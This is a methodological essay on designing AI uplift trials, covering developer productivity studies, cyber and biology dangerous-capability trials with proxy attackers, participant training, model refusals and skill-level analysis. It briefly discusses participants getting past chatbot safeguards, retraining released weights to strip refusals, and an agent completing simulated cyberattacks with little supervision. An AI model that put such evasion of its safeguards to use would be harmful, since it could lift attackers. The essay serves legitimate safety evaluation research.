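In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks the following February. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers (confidence interval for the change in time: −38% to +9%) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so on their own the results are consistent with either a useful speed-up or a modest slowdown.

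METR lost developers who refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the withheld tasks and that the pay cut probably contributed, but because both changed at once, the study cannot measure the effect of either.

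An invented example shows how withheld tasks shrink the estimate. A group of developers has 100 tasks that each take 2 hours without AI. AI cuts the time by only 5% on 60 of them, to 1.9 hours each, and by half on the other 40, to 1 hour each. The developers know which 40 tasks AI speeds up most and might not submit them.

| AI-friendly tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Hours if all done without AI | Hours if all done with AI | Measured time saved |
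|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 154 | 23% |
| 20 of 40 | 80 | 160 | 134 | 16% |
| 30 of 40 | 70 | 140 | 124 | 11% |
| All 40 | 60 | 120 | 114 | 5% |

Randomization still makes a fair comparison among the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent their work. A larger trial would not fix this. If developers kept the same habits, 10,000 tasks would only give the researchers a more precise estimate of the effect on submitted tasks.

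Abandoning tasks after they have been randomized biases the comparison between working with and without AI. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly abandon the long ones, the remaining tasks without AI take less time on average, and AI looks less useful than it is.

METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true benefit. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI helps most on the withheld tasks, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about AI. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some support for the assumption. It found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD estimates a speed-up of 20%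 if half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have gained unusually much, but this is a rough guess with deliberately generous inputs. TFD also chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gives no margin of error.

METR has suggested several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay. Randomizing people instead of tasks would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks. But it would deter even more of the developers who dislike working without AI, since they might have to do so for the whole study. It would also make the estimate less precise.

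An easier change would be to allow AI on 80% of tasks instead of half. Developers would have to give up AI on far fewer tasks, but the trial would need about 56% more tasks for the same precision. Researchers could also ask developers to log the tasks they withhold from the trial, with forecasts, so readers can see how much is missing.

METR's pilot of November 2026 dropped the condition without AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI, and they couldn't withhold tasks from the study because it assigned everyone the same one.

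Evidence from inside AI companies is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

We cannot infer the effect of current AI from the 2025 slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' skills relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

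### Standing in for attackers

Dangerous-capability trials use proxy participants, people who stand in for attackers, so researchers first decide what kind of attacker worries them and then recruit people with similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot concerned with a "naïve actor", someone without the relevant skills, whom ordinary novices can represent fairly well. A sophisticated attacker is harder to represent, because students are easy to recruit but lack the experience, while professionals have the skills but may not think like someone who intends harm.

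RAND ran a trial of this kind for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recruited 157 people to represent attackers below expert level. Some were novices and others had technical training, sometimes in cybersecurity. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Both groups attempted practice exercises that covered three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

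On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The estimated effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, but the true effects may not be small. If half of the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. With success rates near 50%, the confidence interval would then extend about 22 points on either side of the estimate, so the true gain for novices could be anywhere from zero to 40 points.

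Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. The difference matters in a trial whose participants stand in for a determined attacker, who would benefit from the skills but already has the motivation. If AI mainly kept hesitant recruits from giving up, the trial would overstate how much it would help the attacker. Recording when and why participants stop would help separate the two explanations.

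The trial also found that, among participants who completed an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. Like the average times in the Copilot trial, these figures cover only the people who succeeded.

The findings went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and little supervision. People with the 2025 chatbots had mostly failed the harder exercises despite having eight hours. The agent test had no control arm, and no one was defending the target systems. Even so, when an agent does nearly all of the work, it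 matters less whether participants have an attacker's skills, and more whether a person with harmful intentions would think of using the agent and manage to install it.

### Selection and motivation when the question is danger

People who depend on AI may refuse to join a dangerous-capability trial that could assign them to a control arm without it, which is also the main recruitment problem in the coding trials. Letting them choose their own arm would make the results hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 73% of AI-assisted teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those able to set up an AI agent may have been stronger to begin with.

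Participants in these trials usually cannot withhold tasks, because the researchers set them. But the researchers withhold tasks when they leave out the most harmful steps or replace them with safe substitutes. The estimate is too low if AI would help more with the missing steps than with the ones in the trial, for the same reason as in METR's follow-up, and too high if AI would help less. Experts who know the whole process can judge which is more likely, but the trial itself provides no evidence about this.

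METR could run a small trial because it randomized single tasks. This is rarely practical in studies of attacks, because the steps depend on one another and people carry what they learn from a chatbot in one step into the next. Researchers usually have to randomize people instead, which requires many more participants. In a long trial some participants will quit, perhaps more often in the control arm, where progress is slower. Counting them as failures preserves the comparison between the original groups, but some of those failures will reflect boredom rather than a lack of ability.

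Proxy participants also differ from attackers in how they are paid. The Copilot trial paid more for faster work, while METR paid by the hour and relied on developers caring about their own projects. Cybersecurity studies also vary in how they pay. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Study Stage 4 Released* offers a baseline payment plus $5 to $30 for each objective completed, after a 20-minute skills test used to help decide who continues. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a Stanford recruitment notice, offers experts a flat $2,000 for about ten hours. A flat fee can attract skilled people, but a trial meant to measure danger should also reward persistence. It should pay a fair baseline plus a substantial bonus for success, on the same terms in both arms.

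Even a large bonus cannot reproduce the persistence of someone willing to spend months on an attack, and weak motivation can bias the result in either direction. People who don't care much may give up on technical manuals but still ask a chatbot, which lowers the control arm's results and exaggerates the uplift. If the task is very hard, participants in both arms may give up before the stage where AI would have helped, which makes the uplift look too small. Researchers could find out which is happening by also randomizing the size of the bonus, so that some people in each arm can earn much more than others. If the uplift is about the same at both levels of pay, the participants' limited motivation is less of a concern.

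## Giving participants the AI and teaching them to use it

An uplift trial measures the combined effect of a model and the conditions in which people use it, because no trial can give participants a model by itself. Participants in the AI arm use the model through an interface, with the developer's hidden instructions, filters that make it refuse some requests, and sometimes tools such as web search. They also bring their own habits and receive whatever training the researchers provide. Changing any of these can change the result.

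The hidden instructions given to the AI may also matter. *StudentBench* (2026) describes AI tutors for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. In a pilot, students gained more when the tutor had short instructions, and the main study used short ones. But supplementary groups whose tutors had longer instructions improved more than the main-study groups. Their scores rose by 18.8 percentage points instead of 15.3 with the model Opus 5, and by 19.2 instead of 14.7 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Because the groups took part at different times, the difference could come from the instructions, the students or something else. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to assign them at random during the same period.

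### One model, several ways of using it

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with and without a language model. They compared using the model as a "ghostwriter", which did most of the writing, with using it as a "sounding board", which gave feedback on ads that people had written themselves. They measured quality by the number of clicks each ad got on major social media platforms.

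Using the model as a sounding board improved non-experts' ads and brought them closer in content to the experts' ads. Using it as a ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan's analysis of the texts suggests that people anchored on the model's version and stayed too close to it. The model would have looked useless or harmful in a trial that offered only ghostwriting, and valuable for beginners in one that offered only feedback.

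Feedback may not always be the better use of AI. In experiments with visual ads described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, ads made entirely by AI attracted up to 19% more clicks than human experts' ads, while AI changes to human-made ads brought no significant improvement.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, made the way of working the thing they randomized. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. Before the second story, the students learned some prompting techniques and worked in one of three ways:

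- ChatGPT did everything, and the student could only accept or reject its output.
- The student devised the idea and outline, and ChatGPT drafted and edited the text.
- The student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

On a 7-point scale, students who could only accept or reject the AI's output scored 0.34 points lower than those who wrote their own outlines and 0.32 points lower than those who collaborated with the AI throughout. Everyone had the same model and training, so the difference came from how they worked with the AI. Students finished the second story 36% faster on average than the first, but nobody wrote the second story without AI, so practice may explain part of the speedup.

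When researchers let people use AI as they like, their habits vary widely. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), 331 people wrote marketing campaigns with an AI assistant. They sent it 5.8 messages on average, but some sent one and others sent 20. Free use is reasonable in a trial that aims to forecast how people will use a product. Researchers should still save the conversations so they can tell a weak model from one that people used badly.

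### The 2026 biology study

The same problem arises in studies of whether AI is dangerous. In the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, people using the models often got worse results than the models could get alone.

The study had 57 participants and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to coding problems. The time limit was 1.5 hours for most of the multiple-choice questions and 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI could consult several leading mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

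Only part of the study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with programming experience to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. The other ten participants, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered the remaining six sets of questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. They could carry what they learned from a chatbot into the next question they answered without one. The results for those six sets also depend on just ten people, however many questions they answered.

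The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large gain, and novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the other set, a long task for which everyone received the relevant paper, the control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

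Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on questions about pathogens (41% to 31%) and virology (28% to 22%). Experts still scored higher in molecular biology (33% to 25%). The experts had much less time for each question.

The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them:

| Subject of the questions | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
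| Practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Mixed expert-level exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Comparing novices with the best model is slightly unfair, because they couldn't know beforehand which model would do best. The exam in the last row is weak evidence that people can add something. It had only 18 questions, so the novices' lead was about one question, and a few participants had found exam questions online.

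Novices may have done worse than the models because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Around 83% tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Checking answers is usually sensible, but novices who check expert-level answers may reject correct ones.

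### Reporting what the AI does alone

An AI-alone score is the score of the model's own output with no human user. Researchers should report it beside the results of the two arms, because the arms cannot show whether a small effect comes from a weak model or from people who use a strong one badly. An invented example with two models makes the difference clear:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
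| Control arm | 10% | 10% |
| AI arm | 30% | 30% |
| AI alone | 35% | 80% |

Both models give an uplift of 20 percentage points. To see how much of the model's ability reached its users, divide the uplift by the AI-alone score's lead over the control arm:

Model A: (30 − 10) ÷ (35 − 10) = 80%

Model B: (30 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) ≈ 29%

Users of model A already get most of what it can offer. Users of model B could gain another 50 points by submitting its answers unchanged, so a little practice or a better interface might make it far more dangerous. A trial that reported only the two arms would make the models look equally safe.

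Saved conversations can show whether the model failed to give participants a correct answer or participants failed to use one it gave. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next. Participants used one of three chatbots, all based on models from 2024, or, in the control arm, any source they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they named one in about 69% of cases. Participants using the chatbots included one in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control arm.

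Poor communication therefore accounted for a loss of about 26 points, and people's choice of what to write down accounted for at least 34 more. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the chatbot needed. The second loss isn't surprising, since only about a third of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with users simulated by a language model. The simulated users scored higher than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results, so simulated users are a poor substitute for real participants in an AI arm.

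Creative and writing studies have also found that people using AI did no better than the AI alone. *Creative and Strategic Capabilities*, which tested early chatbots, found that people with AI had more creative ideas than people without it, but that ChatGPT's own ideas were better still. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, ChatGPT's unedited output scored as well as the texts of people who used it.

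People can also improve on the AI, so an AI-alone score is not an upper limit. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4o rated emails that people wrote and a model then revised above emails by either alone, though other AI judges gave different results in some cases. A model that cannot complete a dangerous task alone might likewise help someone who can do the part it cannot.

The comparison is fair only if the model and the participants face the same task. On the longest task in the biology study, participants received the key paper but the models had to find it. The participants' instructions also accidentally left out a requirement worth three of the ten marks in one part. Researchers should give the model the same materials as the participants, run it several times and report the average. They should also report two scores, one from pasting in the task as written and one from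 an expert using prompts and tools to get the best help the model can give. The first shows what an unskilled user could get by copying, and the second is closer to what skilled users may eventually achieve.

### Training before randomization

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, because they wouldn't know how to use it. The same people might succeed six months later. Frequent use doesn't guarantee skill, though. The novices in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues averaged 23 prompts a day and still showed signs of getting less from the models than they could have.

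Guidance on using an AI can have a large effect. *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compared students who reviewed construction engineering using slides, an AI system, or the same system plus a five-step method for questioning it. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that, on a later test taken without AI, students given the method scored 0.86 SD higher than those given slides, while students given the AI alone scored 0.09 SD higher. The test therefore measured learning rather than how well students could work with a chatbot. The researchers excluded people with incomplete records, which may have made the groups less comparable.

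Studies of creative work provide more direct evidence. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) summarizes three studies by Luan, Kim and Zhou in which people developed ideas with AI over several rounds. In the first two, the joint creativity of the person and the AI did not improve, and people increasingly asked for lists of ideas without refining them. In the third, instructing people to exchange criticism with the AI and develop ideas together led to improvement from round to round.

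Evidence about people who already use AI well is harder to interpret. In *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied employees at a technology consulting firm. Tulane University reports that they randomly gave some of the 250 employees ChatGPT for a week, and that those who thought actively about how to approach their work gained most. The study randomized access to ChatGPT, not these habits, so it cannot show that teaching them would produce the same gain.

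Training everyone before random assignment is usually best. Both arms then spend the same time with the researchers, and people who dislike the training can leave before assignment, so their departure doesn't make the arms unequal. Researchers can also test everyone's skill with AI after the training and randomize within skill levels, which spreads strong and weak users evenly between the arms. The practice task should be unrelated to the main one, because otherwise the training may teach participants part of the answer.

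Training both arms teaches the control arm to use a tool they are then forbidden to use, which could tempt more of them to cheat. When contamination is a serious concern, researchers can train only the AI arm and give the control arm a different lesson of the same length. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) used this approach with 58 engineering students, who received either a 45-minute lesson on prompting or an ordinary programming lesson. The students chose their time slots before the researchers randomized the sessions, so they couldn't pick their lesson. In an uplift trial, the control arm's lesson could cover web search, which would also make that arm a stronger comparison.

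The exact advice participants receive may matter less than practice. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), people wrote better prompts after training, and the improvement did not differ significantly across three sets of guidelines. However, comparing people before and after training can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of practice.

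### Models that change during the trial

A developer can suddenly change the chatbot a study relies on, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a medical trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while preparing a cybersecurity study and could no longer use the earlier version.

If both arms work over the same period and an update reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison between them remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. Suppose a model raises the success rate by 10 points before an update and by 30 points after it. A trial with half of its participants in each period would measure a gain of about 20 points, which is too high for the old version and too low for the one now in use. If an update reaches only some of the AI arm, or if the two arms work at different times, the result is even harder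 to interpret.

Ideally, the developer guarantees access to one fixed version of the model for the whole trial. If that isn't possible, researchers can record the version and date of every conversation and ask the model the same short set of questions each week. A sudden change in its score or refusal rate would reveal an unannounced update. Researchers should also start participants in both arms at the same rate, so that they can compare the arms separately before and after the change.

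Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through their study, because real users would have had it too. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. But with so few participants using it, they could easily have missed a large benefit to those who did.

### Refusals

On the longest biology task, two of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested on their own refused most or all requests, and each refusal was scored as zero. That score fairly measures the help a user received, but it doesn't fairly measure what the model could have provided, because it reflects the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

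If a model refuses 40% of questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly, it scores 0.6 × 80% = 48% when refusals count as zero. Without its safeguards it might score close to 80%, or less if the questions it refused were the hardest. Researchers should report the refusal rate separately from accuracy on the questions the model answered.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past safeguards, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The researchers asked participants when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, but not whether it had refused a request. A language model then searched the written notes for complaints about safety filters and found none for 89.6% of participants. Some of these people may have met refusals without mentioning them, and others may never have asked for anything a filter would block. Asking directly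 about refusals after each task and counting them in the saved conversations would have given a better estimate.

A developer can separate the effect of a model's safeguards from the effect of its knowledge by testing two versions under secure conditions, one as it would be released and one trained not to refuse. If people do much better with the version that doesn't refuse, safety depends on the safeguards continuing to work. Testing that version matters most when the developer plans to release the model's weights, since people who download a model can retrain it to remove its refusals.

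### Ordinary users now or skilled users later

Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well users apply AI to a task today with how well they would use a newly launched model after several more years of practice. Safety decisions usually depend on the later performance, but a trial with ordinary users measures only current performance.

A safety trial should therefore prioritize skilled users. People will keep learning to use a model after its release, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. In the invented example, ordinary users of model B succeeded 30% of the time. If trained users reached 60%, a trial without them would have measured only half the success rate that other users could soon reach.

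There are two reasonable objections to training participants. A few hours of training can't reproduce years of experience, so even trained participants may do worse than future users. Intensive coaching could also exaggerate the current danger, because most attackers have no expert beside them to improve their prompts. If the budget allows, it is best to include both ordinary users, to estimate the present risk, and trained users, to estimate the risk over the model's lifetime. If there is money for only one AI arm, it should consist of trained users, because underestimating the danger is the worse mistake.

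Skill in using AI may also come to matter less. For tasks that an agent can finish by itself, like the simulated cyberattacks in Sperisen and colleagues' test, the AI's score on its own may predict future misuse better than the performance of people still learning to use a chatbot.

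## Measuring which skill levels gain most

Many studies have found that AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Cruces and colleagues list several, including one of 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, by 30% to 34% among novice or less skilled agents, and by very little among the most experienced. If this held for dangerous tasks too, AI would give the most help to people who now lack the skill to do harm. But in some trials stronger performers gained more, and some common ways of comparing gains across skill levels would show weaker performers gaining more even if the AI had no effect.

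### Testing for a difference between skill groups

Researchers should measure skill before anyone gets the AI, because a later score may already reflect the AI's help. They can then sort people into bands, such as weak, average and strong, and randomize within each band. To test whether the effect differs between bands, they add an interaction term to a regression. Cruces and colleagues, whose participants in Argentina solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, compared people with more and less education:

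Y = β₀ + β₁ × High + β₂ × AI + β₃ × High × AI + u

Y is a person's score, High is 1 for the more educated group and 0 for the less educated, AI is 1 for the AI arm and 0 for the control arm, and u covers everything else that affects the score. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β₁ is the gap between the two groups without AI.
- β₂ is the effect of AI on the less educated group.
- β₂ + β₃ is its effect on the more educated group.
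- β₃, the interaction, is the difference between those two effects.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, an interaction of about −0.41 SD. This narrowed the gap to 0.139 SD, about a quarter of its size without AI.

Showing that novices gain more than experts requires testing the interaction, which is the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. Some researchers instead test each group separately and mistakenly conclude that novices gain more if the effect is significant for novices but not for experts. Suppose the estimated effects are 0.40 SD for novices and 0.30 SD for experts, each with a standard error of 0.20. Only the novice effect is significant at the usual threshold, but the difference between the two effects is 0.10 SD with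 a standard error of 0.28, which is far from significant.

Even convincing evidence that AI helps some skill levels more than others doesn't show that skill causes the difference. Trials randomize access to the AI but not skill, and skilled people may also be older, more confident or more interested in the task.

### Regression to the mean

A simpler method, plotting each person's improvement against their starting score among those who had AI, can mislead. The plot usually slopes downwards, with the weakest starters improving most, but it would do so even if the AI were useless.

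A test score depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a familiar topic or a generous grader. The people with the lowest scores have, on average, been unlucky as well as weak. Their luck will probably be better next time, so their scores will tend to rise, while the top scorers will tend to fall back. This is regression to the mean. If two tests have the same average and spread, and r is the correlation between them, a person's expected second score is

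average + r × (first score − average)

Take an invented trial with an average of 4 points, a correlation of 0.4 (about the same as in Noy and Zhang's control arm), and an AI that adds exactly one point to everyone's second score:

| First score | Expected change, control arm | Expected change, AI arm | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.2 | +2.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |

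The true effect of the AI is one point for every writer, found by subtracting the change in the control arm from the change in the AI arm. The AI arm alone would suggest that the AI greatly helps weak writers and slightly harms strong ones, but the control arm shows the same slope without any AI.

Even with a control arm, a noisy first test can hide differences in gains. If luck puts many strong people in the weak band and many weak people in the strong band, the bands are more alike than they should be, and a real difference in gains will look smaller. Averaging several tests gives a better measure of skill. With a correlation of 0.4 between single tests, someone who scores one point below average on one test will probably be only 0.4 points below on the next. If they score one point below average across three tests, the expected shortfall on the next is 0.67 points.

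Regression to the mean may have exaggerated one of the best-known results in this field. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants with the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. All the consultants first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it. Of these consultants, 385 worked through up to 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. On a 10-point scale, quality averaged 4.4 in the control arm, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 plus the overview.

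Cruces and colleagues cite the trial's gains by skill level, about 43% for consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task and 17% for those in the top half. But the trial paper's chart comparing the two halves covers only people who had AI. Across all three arms, consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main one. AI may partly explain this weak link, since two-thirds of the consultants had it, but the two halves would probably have moved closer together without it. Showing the same halves in the control arm would show by how much.

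The consultants' final scores were more spread out with AI. The SD was 0.45 points in the control arm, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. If AI had made their work more equal, the spread would have been smaller. This comparison is a useful check because it doesn't use scores from the first task, so regression to the mean cannot distort it. AI may have reduced the advantage of people who did well on the first task while creating new differences, perhaps between people who used it well and people who used it badly.

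### When everyone submits the AI's draft

Less skilled people can also gain more when the AI's work replaces everyone's own. Suppose an AI's draft scores 5 out of 7 and everyone submits it unchanged. A writer who would have scored 3 gains 2 points, one who would have scored 5 gains nothing, and one who would have scored 6 loses a point. The gap closes completely, and a well-run trial would correctly find a large interaction between skill and AI access. But that result is little help in predicting who would gain most on tasks the AI cannot finish. If the AI could do only the first half of a job, a weaker writer might get stuck at that point while a stronger one carried on.

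Substitution probably explains much of the narrowing in Noy and Zhang's trial, and there are signs of it in the Argentina trial too. Participants there who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the task even if they put in little effort. On follow-up questions without AI, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard, though participants chose their own level of effort, so this comparison is not randomized. In the AI arm, the gap between the education groups was 0.139 SD on the task and 0.200 SD on the follow-up questions. On those questions, the less educated group kept a modest benefit of about 0.17 SD over its control group, so the assistant had not merely substituted for their own thinking.

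Researchers can look for substitution by comparing each skill band's average score with the score the AI gets alone. If every band scores close to the AI, people are probably handing in the AI's work.

A ceiling effect looks similar but comes from the scoring scale. Suppose the scale ends at 7 and AI improves every text by 2 points. A text that would score 4 without AI rises to 6, but one that would score 6 can rise only to 7, so the stronger writer appears to gain half as much. A control arm doesn't correct this, because the top of the scale limits scores mainly in the AI arm. The remedy is a harder task or an outcome measure with more room at the top. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task to make it challenging for the less educated group but still possible without AI, and scores in their AI arm were still well spread out.

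*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some of its customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested replies. When the researchers divided agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings, those with lower ratings gained most. In the top group, agents with access received worse ratings than those without, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem. A ceiling effect cannot explain this, because it can only hide a gain, and neither can regression to the mean, because it would affect the control arm too. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

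### Tasks the AI cannot finish

The other 373 consultants in the BCG trial advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet they received seemed complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong without human guidance.

In the control arm, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a prompting overview. The overview may have reduced accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI arms was not quite statistically significant. Graders who did not know the correct answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent, even when they were wrong. Skill still mattered, as consultants who had solved the first case were about 11 percentage points more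 likely to solve the second.

The researchers chose this single task because the model failed at it, and today's models might well solve it. Still, the same model, used by the same kind of staff at the same firm, produced a large benefit on one set of tasks and substantial harm on this one. A trial that includes only tasks the AI does well therefore won't measure its effect on the rest.

A second trial at BCG tested whether AI could help people do work beyond their own skills. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, studied 573 consultants, most with little or no coding experience, as they attempted data science tasks. The researchers randomly gave them either GPT-4 and a 20-minute lesson on using it, or an equally long lesson on the websites that programmers normally consult. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks,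 drawn from a coding task, a statistics task and a prediction task based on football results. The researchers designed all three so that ChatGPT would give a wrong answer on its own. 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI as a benchmark.

Consultants with AI scored 49 percentage points higher than the control arm on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. They still scored below the data scientists. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, puts the gaps at about 14 points on coding, 12 on statistics and 26 on prediction, with the coding figure the least certain.

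ChatGPT could not produce fully correct answers here, so copying cannot account for them. But almost no consultants solved the whole coding task, so the main score was the share of steps they got right, and ChatGPT could probably have got some of those steps right alone. Scoring ChatGPT alone on the same scale would have shown how much the consultants added.

After the tasks, everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the AI arm had learned more. Participants in that arm had also become more overconfident about what ChatGPT could do. Two 90-minute sessions are a short time to learn data science, so the trial doesn't rule out learning over months of use. Someone who misuses AI only once may not need to learn anything, as long as the AI remains available.

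The earlier version also reports the effect of AI by coding experience, in percentage points:

| Task | Never coded | Basic coding | Competent coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 55 | 42 | 51 |
| Statistics | 31 | 17 | 16 |
| Prediction | 9 | 14 | 27 |

On the statistics task, people who had never coded gained 15 points more than competent coders (95% confidence interval 3 to 28). On the prediction task, competent coders gained 18 points more, but the evidence is weak because the interval runs from 4 points less to 39 points more. This task was the most open-ended, since participants had to choose their own method, and people who knew some programming may have been better at directing the AI. The results would still have been misleadingly simple if the trial had included only the statistics task.

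### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest case of stronger performers gaining more comes from a study of small businesses. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023 and randomly gave half of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide. The guide served as a placebo, so both groups received something that might prompt them to think about their business.

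Otis and colleagues dealt with regression to the mean unusually well. They surveyed everyone three times before the trial, averaged the results, and randomized within groups of similar performance. They then ran four more surveys and combined revenue and profit into one index. Their online appendix reports results for the weaker and stronger halves of both arms across all seven surveys, so readers can see how each half changed without AI.

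On average the adviser made little difference, with an estimated effect of 0.05 SD (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). The two halves differed:

| Entrepreneurs | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 |
| Difference, with controls | 0.27 SD | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The weaker half did almost 10% worse with AI, and the stronger half may have done about 15% better. The stronger half's gain is uncertain on its own, but the difference between the halves is reasonably well supported. Otis and colleagues had planned three comparisons, by performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and after they corrected for this, the p-value for the difference by performance rose from 0.01 to 0.03. They found no clear difference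 by gender or earlier ChatGPT use.

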